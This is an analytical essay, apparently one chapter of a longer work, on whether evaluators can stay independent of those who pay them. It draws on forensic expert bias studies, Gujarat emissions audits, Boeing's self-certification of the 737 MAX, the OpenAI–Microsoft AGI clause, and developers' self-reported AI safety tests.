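The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not explain the differences. According to *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, a press release from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, not every expert showed bias. But it is hard to tell which experts were biased, because none of them scored the same file for both sides. An expert who gave a high score for the prosecution might have given the same score for the defence. The Gujarat researchers could at least compare the same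 audit firms under both systems.

### What later studies add

Random assignment prevented the experts from choosing a side, as they can in real cases. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases. About 68 per cent said they would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9 per cent would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The defence-leaning group had only 18 people, and Neal asked about willingness rather than examining actual evaluations. Still, self-selection could make partisanship greater in court than in the experiment.

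The bias could also be stronger in real cases because an expert may spend much longer than 15 minutes with a lawyer. But experts in a real case know that the other side may question them in front of a judge, which might make them more careful. *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, a review by Curley and colleagues, warns that flaws in method and doubts about realism limit what people can conclude from research on bias among forensic examiners.

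In one follow-up, McAuliff and Arter had experts evaluate a police interview with a child. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports their conclusion that allegiance sometimes, but not always, affects how experts process evidence. According to the abstract, bias may be more likely when the evidence is not "blatantly flawed", despite what the headline suggests. If an interviewer has obviously suggested answers to a child, the prosecution's expert can see it too.

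There is also evidence that people can use the PCL-R consistently. Harris, Rice and Cormier (2013), in *Research and Clinical Scoring of the Psychopathy Checklist Can Show Good Agreement*, compared trained clinicians' scores for 58 offenders with those of a very experienced researcher. Their result suggests that the disagreement in Murrie's experiment was not an unavoidable fault of the checklist. It doesn't contradict his result, because they did not test what happens when opposing sides hire the evaluators.

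A more structured test only partly solves the problem. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, a survey of 109 experts, found that those who usually worked for the defence favoured reporting reoffending rates over five years, while those who usually worked for the prosecution favoured rates over ten years, which are higher because they cover a longer period. Two experts can therefore agree on a score and still give a court different impressions of the danger. The survey can't show whether working for one side caused these preferences or attracted experts who already had them.

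### Deliberate falsification and unconscious drift

The two experiments seem to have found different kinds of bias. Many of the Gujarat auditors were probably inventing readings, since their fees were often too low to pay for the measurements and too many results fell just below the limit. The back-checkers also found more very low readings than the auditors reported. An auditor who never took the sample might well write down a number just under the limit even for a very clean plant, whereas one who only wanted to favour the plant would have no reason to make it look dirtier.

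Murrie's experts looked at the files they were paid to score, and their fee did not depend on the result. The researchers then showed them how their scores compared with the others and asked who was most vulnerable to bias. Pacific Standard reports that public employees suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced experts. This looks more like unconscious bias than lying. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests it might happen because experts start to feel part of a team or give more weight to evidence that fits the client's case. Short (2024) still described the mechanisms as unclear in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*.

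Neither experiment could directly show the evaluators' motives. Some auditors may have measured honestly and given the plant the benefit of the doubt, and some experts may have adjusted their scores in the lawyer's favour because the lawyer had hinted at more work.

The distinction matters for legal rules like the fraud-only test in *Wunderlich*, which could catch an auditor who invented readings, if the fraud could be proved, but not an expert who sincerely gave a score three points too high. Murrie's results support Justice Jackson's dissent in that case.

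The remedies also differ in which kind of bias they can address. The table is based partly on reasoning, because neither experiment tested these remedies separately.

| Remedy | Deliberate falsification | Unconscious drift |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the evaluator | Makes a lenient reputation less valuable | Helps if the evaluator no longer works for one side |
| A common fund pays a flat fee | Stops a party withholding the fee, but not paying a bribe | May weaken loyalty, but a flat fee alone is not enough |
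| Someone repeats the evaluation without warning | Makes lies easier to detect | Can reveal a consistent lean |
| Accuracy affects pay | Makes lying expensive | Helps if evaluators learn from their errors |
| The evaluator doesn't know who is asking | Makes it harder to know which lie would pay | Removes the cue that causes the lean |
| A structured test replaces open judgement | An evaluator can still invent the data | Leaves less room for a lean |

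Random assignment served different purposes in the two experiments. In Gujarat, it stopped the plants from choosing their auditors, who then worked for a central scheme. Murrie's team randomly assigned experts to one side or the other, and the experts still favoured the side they were given. A buyer who chooses its engineer at random but then treats the engineer as part of its team has probably done little to make the engineer independent.

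Back-checks work best when there is something to measure again. An engineering college can take another sample of wastewater ten days later, but no instrument gives an offender's true psychopathy score. A second expert can show that the first gives unusually high scores, but not necessarily which of them is right. Another risk, raised by Duflo and colleagues, is that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors, which a two-year trial would probably miss.

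*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* recommends structured methods, but says evaluators often have more faith in willpower and introspection. Introspection is a poor defence against this bias because people see it mainly in their colleagues.

Hiding the client's identity seems more promising. Murrie's institute at the University of Virginia (ILPPP) offers evaluations in which the expert does not know which side made the request. *Innovative Referral Strategies*, the institute's description of the service, says this is practical for questions such as whether someone is fit to stand trial, but not for every kind of case. The institute also encourages the prosecution and defence to request an evaluation together. A construction engineer who attends the buyer's meetings every week will know who the client is, but a buyer and contractor could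 still appoint a certifier jointly.

### What happens when the evaluator is an employee

Neither experiment tested evaluators employed by the maker. The Gujarat auditors worked for outside firms, and each audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. Murrie's experts had no continuing job with the lawyer who hired them. An employee who fails the company's product may risk a salary and a promotion, and may have to explain the decision to longtime colleagues. These pressures seem likely to make both kinds of bias worse, but the experiments give no basis for estimating by how much.

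An employee may also know things that an outsider would miss. That knowledge mattered little in Gujarat, where any qualified team could sample the same pipe, but it matters more when the evaluator has to understand how something works before knowing what to test. Duflo and colleagues accept that in complex work, such as auditing a company's accounts, it may be better to keep an auditor with the same client for longer than a year. They did not test how much bias would be worth accepting for that knowledge.

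The experiments also didn't test anyone who, like the buyer's engineer, makes the decision that takes effect. The Gujarat auditors only reported to a regulator, and Murrie's experts thought they were advising one side in a case that others would decide. Perhaps people are more careful when their own decision takes effect, or perhaps the stakes make it harder to disappoint an employer.

Griffin and Tang (2011), which Duflo and colleagues cite, compares two teams at the same credit rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more commercially minded ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency was rating other companies' products, so this is not quite the same as an engineer certifying their own employer's work. But the study suggests that employees of the same company can reach different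 conclusions depending on how closely their work is tied to sales.

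## Boeing's engineers as the regulator's certifiers: the 737 MAX

The manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking required before a new American airliner can carry passengers. They act for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the manufacturer pays their salaries. Their work carries the regulator's authority, but it is still first-party evaluation, with the usual temptation to approve too much.

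The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. It did this more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second.

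The fullest account of how MCAS got through certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) comes from a panel that the FAA set up, with members from NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The two accounts largely agree on the facts, but the committee took some of them from the panel, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

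### Who appoints the engineers

Before airlines can fly a new design, the FAA has to issue a type certificate confirming that the design meets FAA safety standards. The manufacturer must show that the design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of finding compliance to qualified people in the industry, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years.

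Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to certify work on its behalf. They might be a manufacturer's employees or independent consultants, and a contact at the FAA oversaw each engineer's work. In 2005 the FAA created a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, under which it delegates this work to the company. An experienced company such as Boeing chooses the engineers itself, with little involvement from the FAA. By 2019 Boeing's unit under the programme had about 1,500 members, whom Boeing paid and supervised.

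A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. The threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembered. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA very rarely removed anyone, and described one case under the older system that took more than three years.

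The new programme also put Boeing's managers between the engineers and the FAA, partly so that the FAA's experts would receive fewer enquiries. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an engineer with a problem first had to try to solve it inside Boeing's unit. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only to clarify an approved method of showing compliance, and the engineer then had to summarise the conversation for the unit.

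The FAA still issues the type certificate, oversees the company's unit and chooses which tasks to keep for itself. It was supposed to keep the safety-critical and novel parts of a design. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. That share, 87 per cent, was not unusual, as four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. Which tasks the FAA delegated seems more important than how many. It kept the safety documents that covered MCAS at first, but later delegated those too.

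### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX was a version of the older 737 with larger engines, which Boeing had to mount further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, the control column slackened when the rules required its resistance to increase smoothly. Boeing's solution was MCAS, software that brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, if the angle of attack was too high. A sensor on the fuselage measured this angle, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

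In June 2013 a Boeing employee wrote in the minutes of a meeting that emphasizing that MCAS was a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside Boeing but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s had. One of the engineers acting for the FAA approved the decision.

Boeing told the committee that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. That may well be true, but the FAA could know about MCAS and still have little reason to examine it closely. This is the clearest example of dependence in the MAX's history, because Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid scrutiny and its own employee approved the wording that helped it do so. The engineer need not have been dishonest. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, partly because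 a military tanker already had a version, but the panel thought the MAX's version was different enough to count as novel.

MCAS originally worked only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned it to work at low speeds as well and gave it more power to move the stabiliser. Three FAA offices needed to know:

- **The office that oversaw Boeing's unit.** Boeing did not update the certification plans or tell this office, which learned of the redesign only after the first crash.
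- **The office that set pilot training.** Boeing asked this office to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The office agreed without knowing about the redesign, and it too found out only after the first crash.
- **The FAA's test pilots.** They knew, because the redesign affected tests in which they took part, but their office did not tell the other two.

Boeing's commercial interests may have contributed to its failure to tell the first office. But the test pilots worked for the FAA, and Boeing did not control their salaries. Their office's failure to communicate could have happened even if every engineer certifying the MAX had been a government employee. Even a fully independent engineer working from the old certification plans would have judged the wrong version of MCAS.

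### The safety assessment that nobody updated

Boeing's formal safety assessment had the same problem, since it covered Revision C of the software requirements, which included only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, during flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of risks or failures in the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it did not think low speeds required a new assessment.

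Two other assumptions hid the danger. Boeing assumed that pilots would rebalance the aircraft after each unwanted movement, so it concluded that several activations were no worse than one. When it studied sensor failures, it considered only the combination it thought was worst, in which one of the two angle-of-attack sensors failed completely and the other gave a false reading. It had already classed this combination as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and a false reading from that sensor was enough to activate the system.

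Suppose the left sensor reads 25 degrees and the right reads 5. Software that compares the two can detect the fault and avoid moving the stabiliser, but if it reads only the left sensor, it will respond as if the nose were dangerously high and push it down.

Boeing generally assumed that a pilot would react within four seconds if the stabiliser began moving by itself, but it had some evidence that this was too optimistic. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". An airline crew facing several alarms at once could easily be slower than a test pilot, though one slow response does not show how most pilots would do. The committee found that several of the engineers acting for the FAA knew about this test and never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to.

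In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with MCAS in flight, one of these engineers asked whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor sent MCAS false data, and colleagues largely dismissed the concern. Nobody passed either question on to the FAA. Repeated activation and false sensor data were both central to the crashes in 2018 and 2019.

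In these two cases the engineers knew enough to see the problem, but their colleagues at Boeing decided whether it was serious. Those colleagues could honestly believe that a design which met the rules was safe, so a concern could be dismissed without Boeing threatening anyone. Someone outside the company might have been harder to reassure, but might also have let the concern drop if they had no duty to report it.

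### How many engineers felt pressure

In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its unit. More than 520 took part, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The main figures were:

- 39 per cent of respondents, or about 200 people, had perceived possible undue pressure.
- Four fifths of those people, or about 160, had perceived it more than once.
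- 29 per cent of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The committee gives no response rate. If the unit was about as large as it was in 2019, roughly a third of its members answered. People who had felt pressure may have been keener to answer, or more afraid to. But even if no one who didn't answer had felt pressure, the 200 who reported it would be about 14 per cent of the unit.

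The survey does not show that 200 engineers were told to pass something unsafe. Respondents also mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles. A government inspector might complain about the first two, so not all of this pressure came from working for Boeing. Boeing's chief executive at the time told Congress that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, but that is a weak defence if more than a quarter were worried about doing so.

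The FAA had already investigated Boeing and found that employees who were supposed to represent the regulator were representing the company. Under a 2015 settlement, the two most senior people in their unit had to stop advocating for Boeing.

The FAA's own staff also felt pressure from industry. Between late 2019 and early 2020, 1,814 of the 7,147 people in its safety organisation answered a survey. Of the respondents in the part that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. The committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on Boeing's 787. Moving certification to government employees would therefore weaken the manufacturer's influence but probably not remove it.

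### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation say that a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. The history of MCAS supports this, since two of Boeing's engineers asked about the weaknesses that later proved fatal. An FAA engineer who saw the aircraft only occasionally might not have thought to ask.

They also point to the scale of the work. Certifying the MAX took about five years and produced a huge amount of paperwork. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Boeing's unit had about 60 members for every FAA engineer. The same office covered five families of Boeing aircraft, did some certification itself and audited the unit. Most aviation authorities also delegate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself reduce safety, provided the regulator stays properly involved.

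But a regulator with 24 engineers can't stay closely involved in everything. Government auditors found in 2015 that the FAA's checks on companies' units often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors, rather than threats to critical systems. Limited oversight was a separate weakness from the certifiers' dependence on Boeing. More FAA engineers could have caught more of Boeing's mistakes even if Boeing still paid the people who certified its aircraft, and independent certifiers would also have needed someone to check their work.

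The other argument for delegation is the safety record. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights, which makes it hard to believe that delegation is reckless in general. But pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve credit, and many of the aircraft flying in those years were certified before manufacturers began choosing the engineers. The record also leaves out the two MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft.

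The committee notes that Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under the new programme and that the FAA had to ground both. But the 787 is a poor example of the harm done by delegation, because the FAA grounded it in 2013 over problems with its lithium batteries, for which the FAA itself had set nine special safety conditions.

The panel believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer. This seems right, because an FAA expert who saw a full description of MCAS would have had a good chance of noticing that it relied on a single sensor. However, the judgement is made in hindsight, and the FAA's test pilots did know about the redesign. Delegation seems reasonable for routine parts of an aircraft, where the standards are well understood and mistakes are easy to find. It is much harder to justify for a new system that can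 move the stabiliser without the pilot's command, especially when the company has a commercial reason to describe it as old.

### What Congress changed

The panel had recommended that Boeing's engineers be able to speak to the FAA without fear of reprisal. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made several changes:

- The FAA must approve each engineer whom a manufacturer newly selects for its unit, starting in 2022.
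- A company's employees may not interfere with an engineer's work for the FAA. Interference includes harassment, threats and giving the engineer other duties that conflict with that work.
- Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid an engineer to contact FAA staff.
- The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain decisions about critical systems.

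The engineer who worried about repeated activation in 2016 could now go straight to the FAA, but would still have to decide to do so while working for Boeing. The ban on interference should help against a manager's threats, but would do little if an engineer sincerely accepts a colleague's reassurance. The check on assumptions about pilots more directly addresses what went wrong in Boeing's safety assessment, and would be useful whoever employed the engineers.

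Boeing still has its certifying authority, which the FAA renewed for three years in 2025. That September, the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is fit to fly. The FAA had taken over issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA now issue them in alternate weeks.

Alternating weeks of inspection let the FAA compare Boeing's inspectors directly with its own, which it could never do with MCAS. If the FAA's inspectors regularly find more faults in their weeks than Boeing's find in theirs, on similar aircraft from the same factory, Boeing's inspectors are probably being too lenient. The comparison works only for faults that an inspector can find on a finished aircraft. It could not have exposed the flaw in MCAS, because that flaw was part of the approved design and every MAX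 had it.

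## Who decides that AGI has arrived: the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave OpenAI the right to decide whether it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do most of the work people do. This question was much vaguer than those Boeing's certifiers faced, because they had detailed safety rules to apply. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). If OpenAI decided that it had built AGI, Microsoft stood to lose rights to the technology it had helped pay for.

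### What Microsoft stood to lose

When OpenAI announced its first deal with Microsoft in July 2019, it said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), a software developer who collected the companies' statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights would have become void once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's own wording suggests that Microsoft would have lost only the new model and kept the older ones. Even that would have hurt Microsoft, because customers would presumably want the new model.

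Fortune reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to OpenAI's published description of its structure, that decision belonged to the board of its nonprofit, which controlled the business. This arrangement could be defended because the nonprofit's mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the clause could have stopped an investor from getting control of such an important technology. But the board was part of one of the two parties, and its decision could end obligations that OpenAI might find expensive.

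Microsoft had some influence over who sat on that board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. California Insider quotes him as saying he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" when OpenAI was replacing its directors. The foundation's current chairman said the outgoing board technically made the appointments. Microsoft had the most to lose from the board's decision about AGI and was suggesting candidates for it, though this doesn't show that Microsoft chose the directors.

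OpenAI was the supplier, unlike a buyer's engineer, so its temptation was to announce success too early, which reportedly worried Microsoft. But unlike the passengers on the 737 MAX, Microsoft would have known about the decision immediately and could have afforded to sue. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for much of its computing power, which gave it a practical reason not to declare AGI on weak grounds.

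Microsoft also knew, when it accepted the clause, that OpenAI would be judging its own models. Unlike a small builder short of work, it could have refused or asked for something in return.

### A definition without a test

The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the Musk trial. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2018 charter uses almost the same words.

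This definition is clear in general but hard to apply to a particular system. Suppose an economy has ten occupations with equal numbers of workers, and a new system outperforms people in six of them. Those six are badly paid and account for 45 per cent of all wages. The system meets the definition if "most" refers to the number of occupations, but not if it refers to the value of the work. The two sides could also disagree about whether the system has to outperform an average worker or an expert, and about how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system can have.

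Small changes in wording can also change the result. Fortune describes OpenAI's public definition as a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. That version leaves out physical work and only requires the system to match humans. A system that did office work about as well as people could meet that definition and clearly fail the one in the contract.

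OpenAI and Microsoft had published no list of tasks, pass mark or testing procedure for AGI, so nobody could check a declaration of AGI by measuring again, as a second engineer can with drainpipe. They could have chosen existing benchmarks, but developers and outside testers already disagree about the conditions for running them.

The two chief executives did not seem attached to the term either. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Nadella had earlier that year dismissed the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist were aiming instead for an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" later. A contract that moves billions of dollars needs a definition that both sides agree on beforehand, even if waiting to define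 the goal may be sensible for a research programme.

### The reported $100 billion criterion

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI in 2023. According to the summary that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

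The companies' announcements of 2025 and 2026 do not mention this criterion, so the evidence for it is press reports of documents that OpenAI had not disclosed. California Insider reports that a Microsoft memo from January 2023, which was evidence in the trial, gave the company a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. The target was to grow with inflation and by a further 20 per cent a year from 2025. The memo makes a figure of about $100 billion for all the early investors plausible, but it doesn't show that the contract used that figure to define AGI.

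If the report is right, the criterion made more sense as a commercial term than as a description of AGI. It protected Microsoft from losing its rights to a system that could never have repaid the investment. But a company might make $100 billion from a popular chatbot that nobody would call generally intelligent. The criterion could also have become harder to meet each year, because four increases of 20 per cent would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion before inflation.

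The reported test would still have required judgement, because it depended on what a system had the *ability* to earn. An accountant can check past earnings, but this would have been a forecast, and OpenAI would have had an interest in an optimistic one.

### An independent panel with unpublished rules

On 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI published a joint account of their new agreement. OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would then verify the declaration. After the reorganisation, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

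The new agreement also reduced how much a declaration could cost Microsoft. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. The main things still at stake were:

- **Research methods.** Microsoft's rights to the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This category included models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI, but not such things as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).
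- **Revenue share.** OpenAI's agreement to share revenue with Microsoft would last until the panel verified AGI, though OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period.
- **Exclusivity.** Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the right to host the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.

These terms ended at different points. The end of the first two depended on the panel, while the third lasted simply "until" AGI. A fourth term limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology. That limit applied only until AGI had been "declared", which, read literally, OpenAI could do alone. The full contract may have been more precise.

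The announcement described the panel as independent, but neither company said who would choose or pay the experts, so outsiders could not judge whether it was. Under the definition used for building certifiers, a panel that OpenAI chose and paid would not be independent. It would be much better for the two companies to appoint the experts jointly and split the cost of paying them, as is usual for construction dispute boards. Even then, it might be hard to find people who understand the most advanced models but have no job, grant or shares connecting them to OpenAI, Microsoft or a competitor.

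The companies also did not say what evidence the panel would see. If OpenAI could choose the test results, it could influence the decision without pressuring the experts. The companies gave no deadline for the decision, and did not say whether it would be final or whether a court or arbitrator could reopen it. Commercial contracts are often confidential, so both companies may have known the answers, but the public could not tell whether the panel would make its own assessment or mostly review OpenAI's.

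A panel also could not supply the missing test, because five experts with no stake in the result could still disagree about what "most" means. As Microsoft and OpenAI described it, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could stop a premature declaration but could not respond if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet.

### Did the companies drop the clause in 2026?

When OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) also said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. The statement did not include the definition, so it is unclear whether the panel would have applied the 2019 wording, the reported profit criterion or something else.

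Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

Many people took this to be the end of the AGI clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the clause is gone. A Brazilian report, Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI no longer has to announce AGI. Willison also concludes that the clause is gone, but says this is his reading of the words about technology progress.

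The April announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, so neither company said in it that the clause was dead. It does establish that most of the clause's consequences have gone:

| Microsoft's position | If the panel had verified AGI under the October 2025 terms | Under the April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Continues through 2032 | Continues through 2032, without exclusivity |
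| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Agreement ends | Payments continue through 2030, up to a cap |
| Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Ends | Already over |
| Rights to research methods | End, if they have not already expired | Not mentioned |

The last row is the main uncertainty. The companies may have given these rights a fixed end date, or they may have left the October rule in place, so that the panel could still have something to decide. The press accounts are probably right that the clause no longer matters much, though the companies' own statements were less definite.

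The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the negotiations were prompted by OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would break their existing contract. If so, the companies changed the AGI terms as part of a wider deal about cloud computing, and the change is little evidence of how close either company thought AGI was.

### One disputed declaration under three agreements

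Suppose OpenAI declares AGI because its new system does most office work better than people, with little supervision. The system can't nurse a patient or lay bricks. Microsoft objects that nursing and bricklaying are economically valuable work too, so OpenAI has declared AGI too early.

Before October 2025, OpenAI's decision would probably have taken effect before any court reviewed it. OpenAI could have withheld the new system, leaving Microsoft to sue for access while competitors sold similar products. The result might have depended on how closely the court examined the decision. If the court asked only whether the board had been honest, as the Supreme Court did in *Wunderlich*, Microsoft would have lost as long as the directors sincerely believed that bricklaying didn't count under the definition of AGI. A court that decided the question afresh would have had to interpret the definition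 for itself.

OpenAI and Microsoft could also have argued over the reported profit criterion. If the system was making $10 billion a year in profit, OpenAI could say that it would make $100 billion in total within ten years. Microsoft could reply that a better system would replace it within two years.

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would have kept its revenue share and other rights while the panel considered the declaration. If, to use invented figures, OpenAI owed $500 million a month in revenue share and the panel took eight months, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft another $4 billion before it got an answer. Delay would have hurt OpenAI, whereas under the older terms it would have hurt Microsoft. If the panel then agreed with OpenAI, the revenue share would have ended and Microsoft would have lost the research methods, but it could have kept using and selling the new system through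 2032.

If the panel sided with Microsoft, the revenue share would have continued. OpenAI could presumably have improved the system and tried again, though the companies did not say how soon, or whether the same experts would judge it. The Reuters commentary *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called a contractual dispute "almost inevitable" because of the money at stake and the opaque terms.

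The April 2026 terms leave much less to dispute. OpenAI keeps paying through 2030 or until it reaches the cap, whether or not anyone thinks it has built AGI, and Microsoft can use the new system through 2032. The companies have replaced most of a difficult judgement with dates and a sum of money, which are much easier to check. A buyer can't do this with a building, because someone still has to check whether the roof leaks. Microsoft now has less reason to demand proof if OpenAI announces AGI, and as a large shareholder it might welcome the news.

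## Who checks AI safety claims: developers' own tests and outside evaluators

Developers make safety claims every time they release a frontier model, whereas a declaration of AGI would have been a rare event. A developer may claim, for example, that a model can't help anyone build a new biological weapon, or that its safeguards will stop people from using it to break into computers. Most of the people who rely on these claims have no contract with the developer and no engineer of their own to inspect the work. The developer's own staff do most of the checking, and outside organisations do some, usually at the developer's invitation.

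### From a threshold to a system card

A developer usually arrives at a safety claim in six steps:

1. It sets a threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that would call for stronger safeguards or a delay.
2. It chooses tests that should reveal whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. It runs them, which includes deciding what tools, instructions and time the model gets, and whether to switch its safeguards off.
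4. It interprets the results.
5. It decides whether to release the model, and with which safeguards.
6. It publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and the findings.

A building contract divides jobs like these between the buyer's side and the contractor, but an AI developer does all of them itself. In ISO/IEC terms, a system card is a first-party declaration, however thorough the tests behind it.

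The developer has to use its judgement from the first step, which is setting thresholds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy. For chemical and biological weapons, it distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help make known weapons, from CB-2, which concerns new ones. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an earlier model's system card, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic made CB-2 harder to reach. The threshold had covered significant help to attackers in general, but now covered only whether a model could replace scarce human experts. In the policy Anthropic called this change a revision, but in the system card it called it a clarification.

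Suppose a model could save a trained team months of planning but couldn't replace the leading virologist the team lacked. It might have crossed the old threshold, but it would stay below the new one. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since a developer learns more about a danger as it tests more models, though Mowshowitz finds the company's explanation very unconvincing. Either way, Anthropic could change its own threshold, while a contractor who disliked a specification would have to ask the buyer to change it.

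Interpreting the results leaves at least as much room for judgment. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help an attacker make a weapon, so developers use substitutes such as virology questions. A model that answers 80 per cent of them correctly is obviously knowledgeable about virology, but somebody still has to decide how much that would help a person in a laboratory.

### Which findings on Claude Opus 5.5 had outside testing

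Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) opens with an executive summary of the findings. The table lists the main findings about serious risks, with the evidence Anthropic cites in that summary.

| Anthropic's finding | Evidence cited in the summary | Outside testing mentioned there? |
|---|---|---|
| It has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities | Anthropic's evaluations, and weaknesses also found in an earlier model | No |
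| It is far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers | Internal measures of how much AI speeds up development | Yes |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 | No |
| There is no sign that it can develop new offensive cyber capabilities | Anthropic's internal tests | No |
| Nobody has found a critical way round its safeguards | Anthropic's own statement | No |

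Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The last column covers only the summary, so a "No" does not prove that Anthropic kept outsiders away from a subject. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators who tested the model before release.

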